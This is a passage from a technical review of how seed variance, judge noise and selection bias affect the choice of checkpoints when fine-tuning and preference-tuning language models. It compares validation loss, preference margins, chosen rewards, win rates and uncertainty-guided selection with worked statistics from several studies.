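A score can improve consistently across seeds even as the outputs get worse in a way the score doesn't show. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reading Llama's activations, further rounds of DPO raised the score from 0.472 after the first round to 0.624 after the fourth, while the share of highly repetitive outputs grew from 11% to 37%. This is a trend across checkpoints, and repeating the run would not remove it.

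Both studies compared seeds, not neighbouring checkpoints. Researchers have measured a spread of about 3.5 points across checkpoints in supervised fine-tuning, but assuming the same spread for DPO would be a guess.

### Repeated runs of other kinds of training

The clearest evidence that a single run can mislead comes from supervised fine-tuning. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, taught existing models to reason in Greek and tested them on 1,000 questions in mathematics, common sense and logic. They spent several weeks trying to raise the accuracy and built five more training datasets. Eventually they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, which controlled the order of the data and the starting values of the small trainable matrices added to the model. The model always chose its most likely token, so sampling could not add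 noise.

| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The scores span 7.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. The largest effect of any change to the data or the recipe was 6.3 points, so a single pair of runs could not show that any of these changes worked.

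Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the sampling error from the choice of the 1,000 questions at ±3.4 points and describe the training variance as roughly twice as large. The ratio is 2.3 if one compares the range of 7.7 points with the 3.4 points. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation across seeds, 4.4 points, is about 2.5 times that. In either case, an error bar that reflects only the choice of questions leaves out the larger source of uncertainty.

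The size of that source of variation is uncertain. If the three runs' scores come from a normal distribution, a 95% interval for its standard deviation runs from about 2.3 to 28 points. But the scores don't look normally distributed, because two are almost identical and the third is far lower. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that about one run in three may fail this way, but one failure in three runs is weak evidence for any particular rate.

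The low score came mainly from logic, not from a general loss of ability. If the average weights the three subjects equally, logic accounts for 6.9 points of the 7.5-point difference between seeds 42 and 43. Each logic question can be answered true, false or unknown. In one case, a new seed cut the share of true statements that the model recognized from 84.7% to 17.3% and left its results on the other two classes unchanged. Because the logic score averages the three classes, this lowers it by about 22 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute the drop to a shift in the model's threshold between "true" and "unknown". A modest change in how the model makes one close decision can therefore change a benchmark score substantially when many questions depend on that decision.

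Other properties hardly varied. With all three seeds, the model typically reasoned entirely in Greek, which was the goal of training. How much runs of the same recipe differ can therefore depend on what is measured.

Training was much more stable in one example of reinforcement learning with a computed reward. In *LODESTAR*, Hsu, Ko and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model to write a short instruction, which a separate language model with fixed weights reads between a retrieved passage and a question. The reward was higher when the instruction made the answering model less certain after misleading passages than after helpful ones. The method used no learned reward model, although two language models had labelled the misleading passages in advance.

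The test score was F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over five sets of questions. Repeating the training with the same seed reportedly changed the score by 0.0010, and changing the seed changed it by 0.0054. Two runs with the same seed can differ because parallel processors do not always add numbers in the same order, which produces tiny rounding differences that training can amplify. Here these differences explain only a small part of the variation between seeds. The method's gain over selecting answers by uncertainty alone was 0.0191, about 3.5 times the change from a new seed.

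Two features of the design probably keep this spread small. Hsu and colleagues always used the checkpoint at step 300, so choosing between checkpoints could not add to the variation. Also, only one short instruction passes from the trained model to the test, so most differences in the weights do not affect the score, and they found that different seeds converged on instructions with similar content. A preference-tuned model writes every token of its answers itself, so differences in its weights can affect the score through any part of an answer.

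### How noisy are the judges?

Researchers disagree about which common benchmark has the noisier judge. AlpacaEval 2 uses a GPT model as the judge and reports win rates. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, and GPT-4 scores every answer out of ten.

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, trust AlpacaEval 2 more than MT-Bench because they often saw the MT-Bench judge give the same model different marks for the same question. In one example, it gave a 5 on one occasion and a 4 on another. On AlpacaEval 2, they evaluated three preference-tuned versions of Mistral-7B three times each. One was trained with SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference policy. The other two were trained with SimUAPO, their extension of SimPO, on ordinary pairs and on a larger dataset.

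| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 28.87 ± 0.15 | 31.84 ± 0.13 |
| SimUAPO | 28.87 ± 0.22 | 32.26 ± 0.02 |
| SimUAPO, larger dataset | 22.37 ± 0.61 | 40.46 ± 0.25 |

Zhu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. When they sent identical responses to the GPT judge twice, MT-Bench results were fairly consistent, while AlpacaEval 2 results varied notably more.

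There is little evidence on either side. Two rounds of judging give only one difference per model, and a single question marked 5 and then 4 is weak evidence about the benchmark's average, because that change would move the average over 160 answers by 0.006. Even if every mark had a standard deviation of 0.5 between repetitions, the standard deviation of the average would be only 0.04. The improvements over DPO that Zhu and colleagues report on MT-Bench are larger, ranging from 0.15 to 0.59.

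The two findings can also both be true, since a judge may often change its marks for single answers and still produce a steady average. The scales differ too. A spread of 0.2 is small for a percentage but large for a mark out of ten. A fair comparison would divide each benchmark's noise by the typical difference in score between the models being compared.

MT-Bench's small number of questions is another weakness, which rejudging can't reveal. If a model's average marks on individual questions have a standard deviation of 1.5, the average over 80 questions has a standard error of 0.17, about four times the judge noise in the example above. This could explain why Wang and colleagues found that MT-Bench scores did not follow the trends on other benchmarks, even if the judge is fairly consistent.

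Wang and colleagues present the small spreads for AlpacaEval 2 as a test of statistical significance, but the spreads come from repeated evaluations of models that were trained once. SimUAPO's raw win rate is 0.42 points higher than SimPO's, which is equivalent to about three of the 805 prompts. That gap is larger than the variation between evaluations, but a win rate of 32% has a standard error of 1.6 points from the choice of prompts alone. Training with new seeds could change the gap further.

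Changing the judge model can affect a score far more than repeating the evaluation with the same judge. Wang and colleagues measured a length-controlled win rate of 41.2% for DPO on Llama-3-8B, while SimPO's developers had reported 48.2%. They attribute such discrepancies to different versions of GPT. For Gemma-2-9B, their figure was 1 point higher than the earlier one, so readers can't correct for the discrepancy by subtracting a constant.

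### The measurements side by side

The variations below are measured in different units and on different tasks, so a larger number does not by itself mean a less stable method.

| Source | Kind of training | Kind of variation | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO on survey answers | Three seeds | Reportedly 0.012 to 0.076 in agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
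| Zhao and colleagues | DPO for reconstructing text | Five seeds, paired differences | Reportedly 0.010, around a gain of 0.089 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Supervised fine-tuning | Three seeds | Standard deviation of 4.4 points, range of 7.7 |
| Hsu and colleagues | GRPO with a computed reward | Same seed run again | Reportedly 0.0010 in F1 |
| Hsu and colleagues | GRPO with a computed reward | Changed seeds | Reportedly 0.0054 in F1 |
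| Block and colleagues | Behaviour cloning of a simulated robot | Checkpoints of one run | Large swings in reward while the loss fell smoothly |
| Wang and colleagues | SimPO and SimUAPO | Three evaluations on AlpacaEval 2 | Standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.61 points |
| Wang and colleagues | Preference tuning | Repeated marks for one MT-Bench question | 5 and 4 out of 10 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Preference tuning | Identical responses judged twice | More variation on AlpacaEval 2 than on MT-Bench |

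## Which measurement should choose the checkpoint?

A win rate on generated responses is the most direct basis for choosing a checkpoint, because users see the answers a model writes. It also takes the most resources to measure, and it is noisy when the set of prompts is small. Less demanding methods score pre-written responses or reuse numbers from the training log, but each can lead to choosing a worse checkpoint.

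| Measurement | What it requires | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | One pass over held-out examples | Its lowest point can come long before or after the answers are at their best |
| Preference accuracy | One pass over held-out pairs | It counts a tiny shift as much as a large one |
| Margin | One pass over held-out pairs | It can grow while the chosen responses become less likely |
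| Reward of the chosen response | One pass over held-out pairs | It covers only responses in the dataset, and it can fall slightly in a good model |
| Learned-reward score | Generated responses and a reward model | It can keep rising after quality has peaked |
| Win rate | Generated responses and a judge | A small set of prompts gives an unreliable ranking, and judges have biases |
| Last checkpoint | Nothing | Training may have gone on for too long |

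### Validation loss can stop training too early or too late

The clearest example of loss leading to the wrong choice of checkpoint comes from supervised fine-tuning. In *Instruct-SkillMix*, Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 4,000 synthetic examples for 15 epochs and saved a checkpoint after each epoch. On 100 held-out examples, they measured each checkpoint's loss and its length-controlled win rate against answers from GPT-4 Turbo. They then ran all 15 checkpoints on AlpacaEval 2.

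| Selection rule | Epoch chosen | Held-out loss | Held-out win rate | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest held-out loss | 2 | 1.18 | 20.4% | 16.5% |
| Highest held-out win rate | 11 | 2.19 | 52.8% | 29.8% |
| Last checkpoint | 15 | 2.24 | 44.1% | 30.8% |

Selecting the checkpoint by loss gave a win rate of 16.5%, while selecting it by held-out win rate gave 29.77%. Using the last checkpoint without any selection did slightly better than selecting by held-out win rate.

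The loss probably rose because the model became more certain of its own wording. Suppose two words fit equally well at some point in an answer, and the reference answers use each half the time. A model that gives both words a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 at that point. A model that gives one word 0.99 and the other 0.01 has an average loss of 2.31, although its text is just as good.

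In DPO, the lowest loss can instead come too late. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model began to decline while its test loss was still falling, so choosing the lowest loss would have selected a checkpoint from after the win rate peaked. Because the error can go in either direction, developers can't correct it with a fixed rule, such as always training for a few epochs past the lowest loss.

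### Two kinds of preference accuracy

Training software for DPO usually reports the share of pairs with a positive margin, which are the pairs that training has moved in the right direction. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest share on validation pairs is a simple rule, and a few pairs with extreme margins cannot dominate the result.

Chen and colleagues studied a stricter measure, ranking accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. The two measures can give different results. For example, training might raise the chosen response's log-probability from -52 to -51 and lower the rejected one's from -50 to -50.5. The margin is positive, so the pair counts as a success on the first measure, but the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability.

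How far the loss must fall to correct a ranking depends on the reference policy. Let c be the rejected response's log-probability minus the chosen one's, both under the reference policy. Chen and colleagues proved that the policy ranks the pair correctly only if

L ≤ -log sigmoid(beta × c)

With beta = 0.1, the loss for that pair has to fall from 0.693 to 0.598 if c = 2, and to 0.127 if c = 20. Gaps this large arise easily when the chosen response is longer, because each extra token lowers its log-probability.

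When Chen and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia on a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings by the time validation loss was lowest. Four widely used preference-tuned chat models ranked only 40% to 42% of another dataset's pairs correctly, or 53% to 54% after a correction for length. Ranking accuracy is evidently a poor guide to whether a model is useful, and Chen and colleagues do not recommend it for that purpose.

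They also tested whether ranking accuracy tracks the win rate during training. They took checkpoints from one epoch of DPO on Pythia, generated 500 responses from each and used GPT-4 as the judge. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the weights were still close to their starting values. As the weights moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. In a second experiment, they trained nine models, each with a different strength for the reference policy's term in the loss. The two measures agreed better when the reference policy had more influence.

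This makes ranking accuracy least reliable late in training, when a developer most needs to know whether to stop. But the experiment used only one model for the win rates, and its prompts came from the training data, so it does not show how the checkpoints would have compared on new prompts.

### The reward of the chosen response

More recently, Tang (2026) compared separate DPO runs of different lengths and settings in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*. The runs trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to handle simulated customer-service requests using software tools. The 161 preference pairs came from the model's own attempts, and each contrasts an action from a successful attempt with one from a failed attempt at the same task.

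Tang tried 16 configurations that varied in beta, learning rate and number of steps, and compared three training measurements with performance on 375 tasks. The chosen reward is the chosen response's gain in log-probability over the reference policy. The table gives the three configurations with published figures.

| Beta | Learning rate | Steps | Chosen reward | Margin | Preference accuracy | Outcome |
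|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 × 10^-6 | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Best overall score |
| 0.20 | 5 × 10^-6 | 150 | -0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking score fell to 0.01 |
| 0.15 | 8 × 10^-6 | 150 | -1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Severe losses on airline and retail tasks |

Selecting by margin or accuracy would have picked the worst of these three models. Ranking them by chosen reward gives the right order, and Tang reports that a positive chosen reward was the most informative signal across all 16 configurations.

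Subtracting the margin from the chosen reward gives the rejected reward, which was -2.80, -4.21 and -6.21. Almost all of the margin came from making rejected responses less likely, even in the best model. Between 100 and 150 steps, the margin grew by 1.10 while the chosen reward fell by 0.31. This drop in the likelihood of chosen responses is called likelihood displacement, and it can't be detected from the margin alone.

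The evidence for a general rule is weak. The best model improved the average task score from 0.338 to 0.355, equivalent to about six of the 375 tasks, and Tang gives no error bars. The drop in banking amounts to about five of 97 tasks. The preference pairs also came from the same tasks as the evaluation, and the useful signal was identified after the results were known. A fair test would fix the rule in advance and apply it to new runs.

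Zero is also an arbitrary cutoff for the chosen reward. In the mathematics experiments of Yan and colleagues, the best models came from data that slightly lowered the likelihood of the chosen responses. A small negative value isn't a reason to discard a model, though a large fall in the chosen reward is a good reason to inspect its outputs.

Measurements on pre-written responses can also miss a mismatch between training and use. Tang trained an earlier version of the agent without the planning instructions it received when deployed, and its average score fell from 0.349 to 0.296. Validation pairs that also lacked these instructions would not have exposed the problem, so the validation prompts should match those in deployment.

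### When the largest margin is a useful rule

The largest margin is a more sensible criterion when the policy keeps generating new pairs. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) used it to choose checkpoints from on-policy DPO runs. In each of 2,000 rounds, the current policy generated 64 pairs of responses, and another language model labelled the preferred response in each.

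The margin on these new pairs rose at first and then fell sharply. Cha and Cho attribute the fall to a collapse in diversity. The policy began to repeat a few high-reward sentences, so the two responses in a pair became almost identical. Cha and Cho kept the checkpoint with the largest margin, just before the collapse.

This rule does not apply to ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset. The chosen and rejected responses in a fixed pair stay different however repetitive the policy becomes, so the margin can keep growing throughout the collapse. That is why the configuration with the largest margin was the worst of Tang's three published configurations, while the largest margin was a reasonable stopping point here.

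For PPO, Cha and Cho used a similar rule based on the spread of rewards. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards rose together early in training. The standard deviation then dropped sharply as the outputs became repetitive, although the mean could still rise. They chose a checkpoint from before the drop that had a high mean reward.

Both rules are plausible ways to avoid a collapse, but Cha and Cho did not compare them with other selection rules. The preference-tuned models had at most 360 million parameters, and every response began from the one-word prompt "The". With varied prompts, differences in prompt difficulty also affect the spread of rewards and could hide a collapse. Measuring the similarity of several responses to the same prompt would check for collapse more directly.

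### Learned-reward scores

A learned reward model can score thousands of generated responses without a human or a large language model as judge. In reinforcement learning, the scores are already in the training log. But with overoptimization, reward can keep rising after quality has peaked, so choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward would tend to select one from after the peak.

Scoring the responses with a different reward model reduces this risk, because the policy has not been trained against that model's errors. The two models can still share a weakness, such as a preference for long answers. They can also produce different estimates of what is valuable. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, used three reward models to estimate how much each of nine data sources contributed to preference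 tuning. The estimates were broadly consistent, but two sources stood apart from the others under one reward model. Checkpoint rankings could depend on the reward model in the same way, although this is an inference from rankings of data.

### Uncertainty-guided selection

Another approach uses only part of the training reward. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, proposed a method called UGCS, which judges a checkpoint by its rewards on the questions that made the model most uncertain. They developed it for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. It works as follows:

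1. During training, the program records the reward and the token probabilities of every sampled answer. There are eight answers to each question.
2. For each checkpoint, UGCS takes the questions from the preceding 100 steps.
3. It computes the uncertainty of each answer as the average negative log-probability of its tokens, and averages this over the eight answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the uncertainty is 0.11, and at 0.6 it is 0.51.
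4. It keeps a small percentage of the questions, p, with the highest uncertainty.
5. It averages the rewards on those questions, and the checkpoint with the highest average wins.

The method needs no validation set or extra generation. Its rationale is that most checkpoints can solve the easy questions, so the hard ones are more useful for judging which checkpoint is better. Averaging over a window also smooths out some of the noise from single batches.

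Nguyen and colleagues trained three models with at most 1 billion parameters on three datasets, using GRPO and three seeds. They ran each training run for 1,000 steps and saved ten checkpoints. They compared UGCS with choosing the checkpoint by average training reward, choosing it by validation reward, and taking the last one. Across four tests, UGCS was best or tied for best in 6 of 12 cases with the first dataset, 9 of 12 with the second and 5 of 12 with the third.

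Counting wins hides the size of the differences. The table averages the published accuracies over the nine combinations of model and training dataset.

| Selection rule | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 38.3% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 19.6% |
| Validation reward | 38.2% | 6.3% | 9.6% | 19.8% |
| Last checkpoint | 37.6% | 6.7% | 10.1% | 20.4% |
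| UGCS | 39.1% | 6.7% | 10.5% | 23.1% |

UGCS's largest gain over the last checkpoint is 2.7 points on AMC 2023, but that test has only about 50 problems, so the gain amounts to one or two problems. The next largest is on MATH-500, where Nguyen and colleagues had chosen p to give the highest accuracy. UGCS beat the last checkpoint by only 0.4 points on OlympiadBench and did not beat it on Minerva Math.

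The score is also based on few questions. At eight questions per step, a 100-step window contains 800, and for the smallest model p = 3 keeps only 3% of them, or 24. Nguyen and colleagues report that a ten-step window worked about as well, but 3% of its 80 questions is only two or three. That seems too few to identify the best checkpoint reliably, so the choice of checkpoint may have made little difference in that experiment.

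UGCS may not work for preference tuning. High uncertainty on a mathematics problem often means that the model can't reliably produce the next step, but on a request for a poem it may only mean that many good answers exist. A learned reward model may also be least reliable on unusual responses, and UGCS would give those responses more weight in choosing the checkpoint.

### How many prompts a win rate needs

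A win rate is based on the whole response, including text unlike anything in the preference pairs. The judge may still favour long or confident answers, so it helps to correct for length and have people read some of the responses. The larger practical problem is that the win rates of good checkpoints often differ by only one or two percentage points.

In Kaur and colleagues' results, 100 prompts were enough to reject the early checkpoints, whose held-out win rates were far lower, but not to choose among the later ones. From epoch 7 onwards, the held-out win rates ranged from 38.5% to 52.8%, while the AlpacaEval 2 win rates ranged only from 28.1% to 30.8%. The correlation between the two over those nine checkpoints is about 0.1. Epoch 14 had the lowest held-out win rate of the nine but the second-highest AlpacaEval 2 win rate.

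Adding prompts reduces this noise slowly. Suppose two equally good checkpoints receive different verdicts on 30% of prompts. The difference between their win rates has a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points with 100 prompts, 1.9 points with 805 and 1.0 point with 3,000. Detecting a real gap of 2 points would take about 3,000 prompts, or 30,000 verdicts for ten checkpoints. By comparison, Kaur and colleagues used a total of 1,500 verdicts for 15 checkpoints.

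Developers can avoid most of this work by narrowing the field first. They can use quick measurements to find checkpoints where diversity has collapsed or the chosen reward has fallen sharply, and a short round of judging to remove the clearly weaker ones. They can then compare the few that remain on a larger set of prompts. This procedure is inferred from the results above and has not been tested for preference tuning.

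### When the last checkpoint is good enough

Keeping the last checkpoint is simple and can work well. In Kaur and colleagues' experiment, the last checkpoint had the highest length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. It also beat the checkpoint chosen by validation reward on three of the four tests that Nguyen and colleagues used. Keeping it avoids the risk of choosing a checkpoint that scored well on the validation prompts only by chance.

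The learning-rate schedule probably makes the choice among the final checkpoints less important. Kaur and colleagues gradually reduced the learning rate to zero, so the weights changed very little near the end of training. Their held-out loss was 2.23 after epoch 12 and 2.24 after each of the last three epochs.

Keeping the last checkpoint fails when the planned run is too long. In Tang's experiment, stopping after 100 steps gave a better model than stopping after 150 with the same beta and learning rate. With batches of eight pairs, 100 steps was already about five passes through the data. Keeping the last checkpoint is therefore safest when an earlier run on similar data has shown how long to train.

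### Choosing the model that becomes the reference policy

The choice of supervised checkpoint affects both the starting quality of preference tuning and what the policy can easily learn, because that checkpoint usually also becomes the reference policy. The KL penalty makes it hard for the policy to learn behaviour that the reference policy almost never produces.

The formula for the best possible policy shows the size of this effect. Suppose a desirable kind of response has a reward 5 higher than every other response, and beta = 1. Optimization multiplies the odds of the desirable kind by e^5, or about 148. If it makes up 1% of the reference policy's responses, its share rises to 60%, but if it makes up 0.0001%, its share rises only to 0.015%.

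Cha and Cho call this the low-recall trap, where recall is how much of the range of possible responses a model covers. They studied it in connection with distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs and tends to lose rare behaviours. Developers often distil a model first and then preference-tune the small one. Cha and Cho compared this order with the reverse, tuning a 360-million-parameter model and then distilling it to 135 million. Over three seeds, the reverse order gave higher rewards and less variation between runs with both PPO and on-policy DPO, but slightly lower recall with DPO.

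Coverage may not be the only cause, since the better reference policy was also the larger model. Their theoretical claim that DPO gives almost no gradient to a pair whose chosen response is very unlikely under the reference policy also needs a correction. At the start of a standard run, that pair has a margin of zero and the same weight as any other, half of beta. Its weight shrinks only as the margin grows during training. If the reference policy favours the rejected response by 20 in log-probability and beta is 0.1, the weight has fallen to 0.119 × beta by the time the two responses are equally likely. DPO therefore gives the pair less weight just as its ranking is about to change, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that DPO rarely corrects wrong rankings.

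A developer choosing a reference policy should look at the range of responses from each supervised checkpoint as well as their average quality. One way is to sample many responses to each prompt and check whether any show the desired behaviour. If a checkpoint produces it 1% of the time, 64 samples have a 47% chance of including at least one example. At 0.1%, the chance is only 6%, so a behaviour that rarely appears even across many prompts may need more supervised examples before preference tuning begins.

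## How much does picking the best checkpoint inflate its score?

If ten people each toss a fair coin 100 times, the highest number of heads will average between 57 and 58, but the winner's next 100 tosses will average 50. Similarly, the checkpoint with the highest win rate is often a good model that also had good luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to new prompts. Selection optimism is the winning checkpoint's score on the data used to select it minus its expected score on new data.

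The highest of ten checkpoint scores will be too high on average, even when each checkpoint's score is right on average.

### The best of ten equally good checkpoints

Suppose that K checkpoints are equally good, that the noise in each score is normally distributed with standard deviation sigma, and that the noise in any two scores has correlation rho. Then

selection optimism = c_K × sigma × sqrt(1 - rho)

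Here c_K is the average value of the largest of K independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two checkpoints, 1.539 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred, so going from ten checkpoints to a hundred raises the optimism by only 63%. Using four times as many prompts halves the optimism, because it halves sigma.

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so at a true win rate of 50%, sigma is sqrt(0.5 × 0.5 / 805), or 1.76 percentage points. If the noise is independent across checkpoints, the score of the best of ten is inflated by 1.539 × 1.76 = 2.7 points. A developer would see a win rate of about 52.7% and might credit the training, although every checkpoint has a true win rate of 50%. If the noise is correlated across checkpoints with rho = 0.5, the inflation falls to 1.9 points.

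The scores are correlated because developers normally test all the checkpoints on the same prompts. If the 805 prompts happen to suit the model, all ten scores rise together. This shared luck has a variance of rho × sigma² and doesn't affect which checkpoint wins. Only the remaining noise, with a standard deviation of sigma × sqrt(1 - rho), can make one checkpoint look better than another.

Developers can estimate rho by counting the prompts on which two checkpoints receive different verdicts. For two equally good checkpoints with a win rate of 50%, the share of such prompts is (1 - rho) / 2. If the verdicts differ on 30% of prompts, rho is 0.4 and the optimism for ten checkpoints is 2.1 points. If they differ on only 5%, as they might for checkpoints saved very close together, rho is 0.9 and the optimism is 0.9 points.

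Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the inflation without assuming equal quality or a single correlation. They designed their method for public leaderboards, where many models attempt the same tasks. It works as follows:

1. Draw a smaller test at random from the tasks, allowing repeats and keeping all the models' results on each task together.
2. Rank the models on the smaller test.
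3. Record how far the winner's score on the smaller test exceeds its score on the full one.
4. Repeat this many times, average the excess and multiply it by sqrt(m / N), where m and N are the numbers of tasks in the smaller and full tests.

The smaller test is necessary because equally good models get different scores on the full test by chance. A redrawn test of full size would tend to preserve those gaps as if they were real, and so underestimate the inflation.

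Across 14 benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To check the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half the tasks and scored them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. These benchmarks compare separate models and systems, but a developer could apply the same calculation to checkpoints by treating each prompt as a task.

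### When some checkpoints are better than others

Real differences in quality reduce selection optimism, because a checkpoint that is far better than the rest doesn't need luck to win. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality and n the standard deviation of the noise that they don't share. If both are normally distributed, then

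winner's apparent lead over the average candidate = c_K × sqrt(s² + n²)

selection optimism = c_K × n² / sqrt(s² + n²)

When s = 0, this formula gives the same optimism as the one for equally good checkpoints. The table applies both formulas to ten checkpoints tested on 805 prompts with rho = 0.5, which makes n about 1.25 points.

| Standard deviation of true quality | Apparent lead | Real lead | Selection optimism |
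|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 1 point | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 points | 5.0 | 4.3 | 0.7 |

Picking the best checkpoint can therefore yield a better model and still exaggerate the improvement. In the middle row, the chosen model is 1 point better than the average checkpoint but appears 2.5 points better.

Hu and Tang studied a different kind of selection, in which language models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores higher. The model's weights never change, so the size of the inflation may not carry over to checkpoints. In nine settings, they picked the best of four rewrites on one set of questions, then remeasured its lead over the average rewrite on separate questions. When the first set had 16 questions, 1% to 51% of the lead remained. The formula's predictions of this share were off by 6 percentage points on average.

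Inflation can build up when the same questions are reused for many decisions. In runs that repeatedly rewrote the instructions, the final score on a reused set of 16 questions was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 reused questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. A developer who tries many training settings and always picks checkpoints on the same 100 prompts runs a similar risk, although Hu and Tang did not test this.

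Scoring the chosen checkpoint on new prompts removes the bias caused by selection, but the score is still noisy. Hu and Tang scored the original and final instructions on 64 questions not used for selection. The average bias in the measured gain disappeared, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Averaging the scores of neighbouring checkpoints is another possible correction.

### The matched-half test

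Chang and colleagues measured in detail how much picking the best checkpoint inflates its score in supervised fine-tuning on small datasets. They completed 75 training runs in 24 configurations, using models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and scored 1,038 checkpoints on mathematics or common-sense questions. The models always generated their most likely token, and a program compared their answers with the correct ones, so neither sampling nor a judge's opinion added noise.

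In the median run, the best checkpoint scored 3.5 percentage points higher than the worst. Noise alone could produce much of this spread. For example, if rho were 0.5, ten equally good checkpoints with 70% accuracy on the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K would span 2.7 points on average. The worst checkpoint is also a poor baseline, since a developer who makes no selection would normally keep the last one. The checkpoint that scored best on the full test beat the last by only 0.97 points on average, and this figure still includes selection optimism.

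To measure the inflation, Chang and colleagues split the test questions randomly in half. They picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. They then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure with 200 different splits. The table gives the average gains over the last checkpoint in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Selection rule | Gain on the half used to select | Gain on the unseen half | Difference |
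|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 1.33 (0.92 to 1.80) | 0.05 (-0.22 to 0.34) | 1.29 (1.01 to 1.59) |
| Most agreement | 0.28 (0.08 to 0.51) | -0.03 (-0.21 to 0.17) | 0.31 (0.22 to 0.41) |

About 96% of the apparent gain from picking the most accurate checkpoint on one half of the questions disappeared on the other half. The halves were almost the same size and both scores are for the same checkpoint, so the difference comes from scoring the checkpoint on the questions used to select it.

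The agreement rule picks the checkpoint whose answers most often match the most common answer among all the run's checkpoints. It doesn't use the correct answers, so a few lucky guesses have less influence on the choice. The chosen checkpoint's score was still somewhat inflated, so selecting without the answer key is not enough to make a reused test fair.

### Three questions about a selection rule

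Chang and colleagues then selected checkpoints on validation examples and scored them on separate test questions, so that selection optimism could not inflate the results. They separated three questions that a single comparison can confuse:

- Does a larger validation set lead to better choices?
- Does selecting by the accuracy of generated answers beat selecting by validation loss?
- Does it beat keeping the last checkpoint?

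They answered these questions with 60 of the mathematics runs, 12 new common-sense runs, and a larger validation set for 12 existing GSM8K runs. The table gives the differences in test accuracy in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The smallest validation set always had 32 examples. The largest had 305 to 313 for the main mathematics runs and 1,024 for the others.

| Comparison | Mathematics | Common sense | GSM8K, larger validation set |
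|---|---|---|---|
| Largest validation set against 32 examples | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.87 (0.55 to 1.32) | +0.40 (0.06 to 0.66) |
| Accuracy against loss | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +1.05 (0.47 to 1.39) | +0.45 (-0.10 to 1.00) |
| Accuracy against the last checkpoint | +0.01 (-0.33 to 0.35) | +0.09 (-0.06 to 0.22) | +0.35 (-0.36 to 1.34) |

More validation data helped in all three sets of runs. Selecting by accuracy clearly beat selecting by loss in the mathematics and common-sense runs, but none of the three sets showed a clear gain over the last checkpoint. The common-sense result is useful confirmation because Chang and colleagues fixed the procedure before training the common-sense models, whereas the main mathematics result comes from a later analysis of existing runs.

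These results are consistent because selecting by loss did harm. In the mathematics runs, it gave a model 0.70 points worse than the last checkpoint, so selecting by accuracy could beat it by 0.71 points and still only match the last checkpoint. Selecting by accuracy on just 32 examples gave models that averaged 0.31 points below the last checkpoint, although the interval for that difference also includes zero. More validation data seems to have made selecting by accuracy less harmful, but not clearly beneficial.

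The interval from -0.33 to +0.35 is compatible with no difference, but also with a gain or loss of 0.3 points, so it doesn't show that the two choices are equally good. To show that, a researcher would decide in advance the largest difference that counts as negligible, then check whether the whole interval falls within that limit. This interval would fall within a limit of 0.5 points but not within one of 0.2 points.

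Gains and losses can also cancel in the average. Selecting by accuracy had a positive average effect in 9 of the 19 mathematics configurations and a negative one in the other 10. Some of these differences are probably noise, so the signs alone don't show where selection would help.

### Why preference tuning may give a different answer

Chang and colleagues reduced the learning rate linearly during each run, which probably made the last checkpoint hard to beat. They also trained on supervised examples, so there was no preference loss or learned reward to overoptimize.

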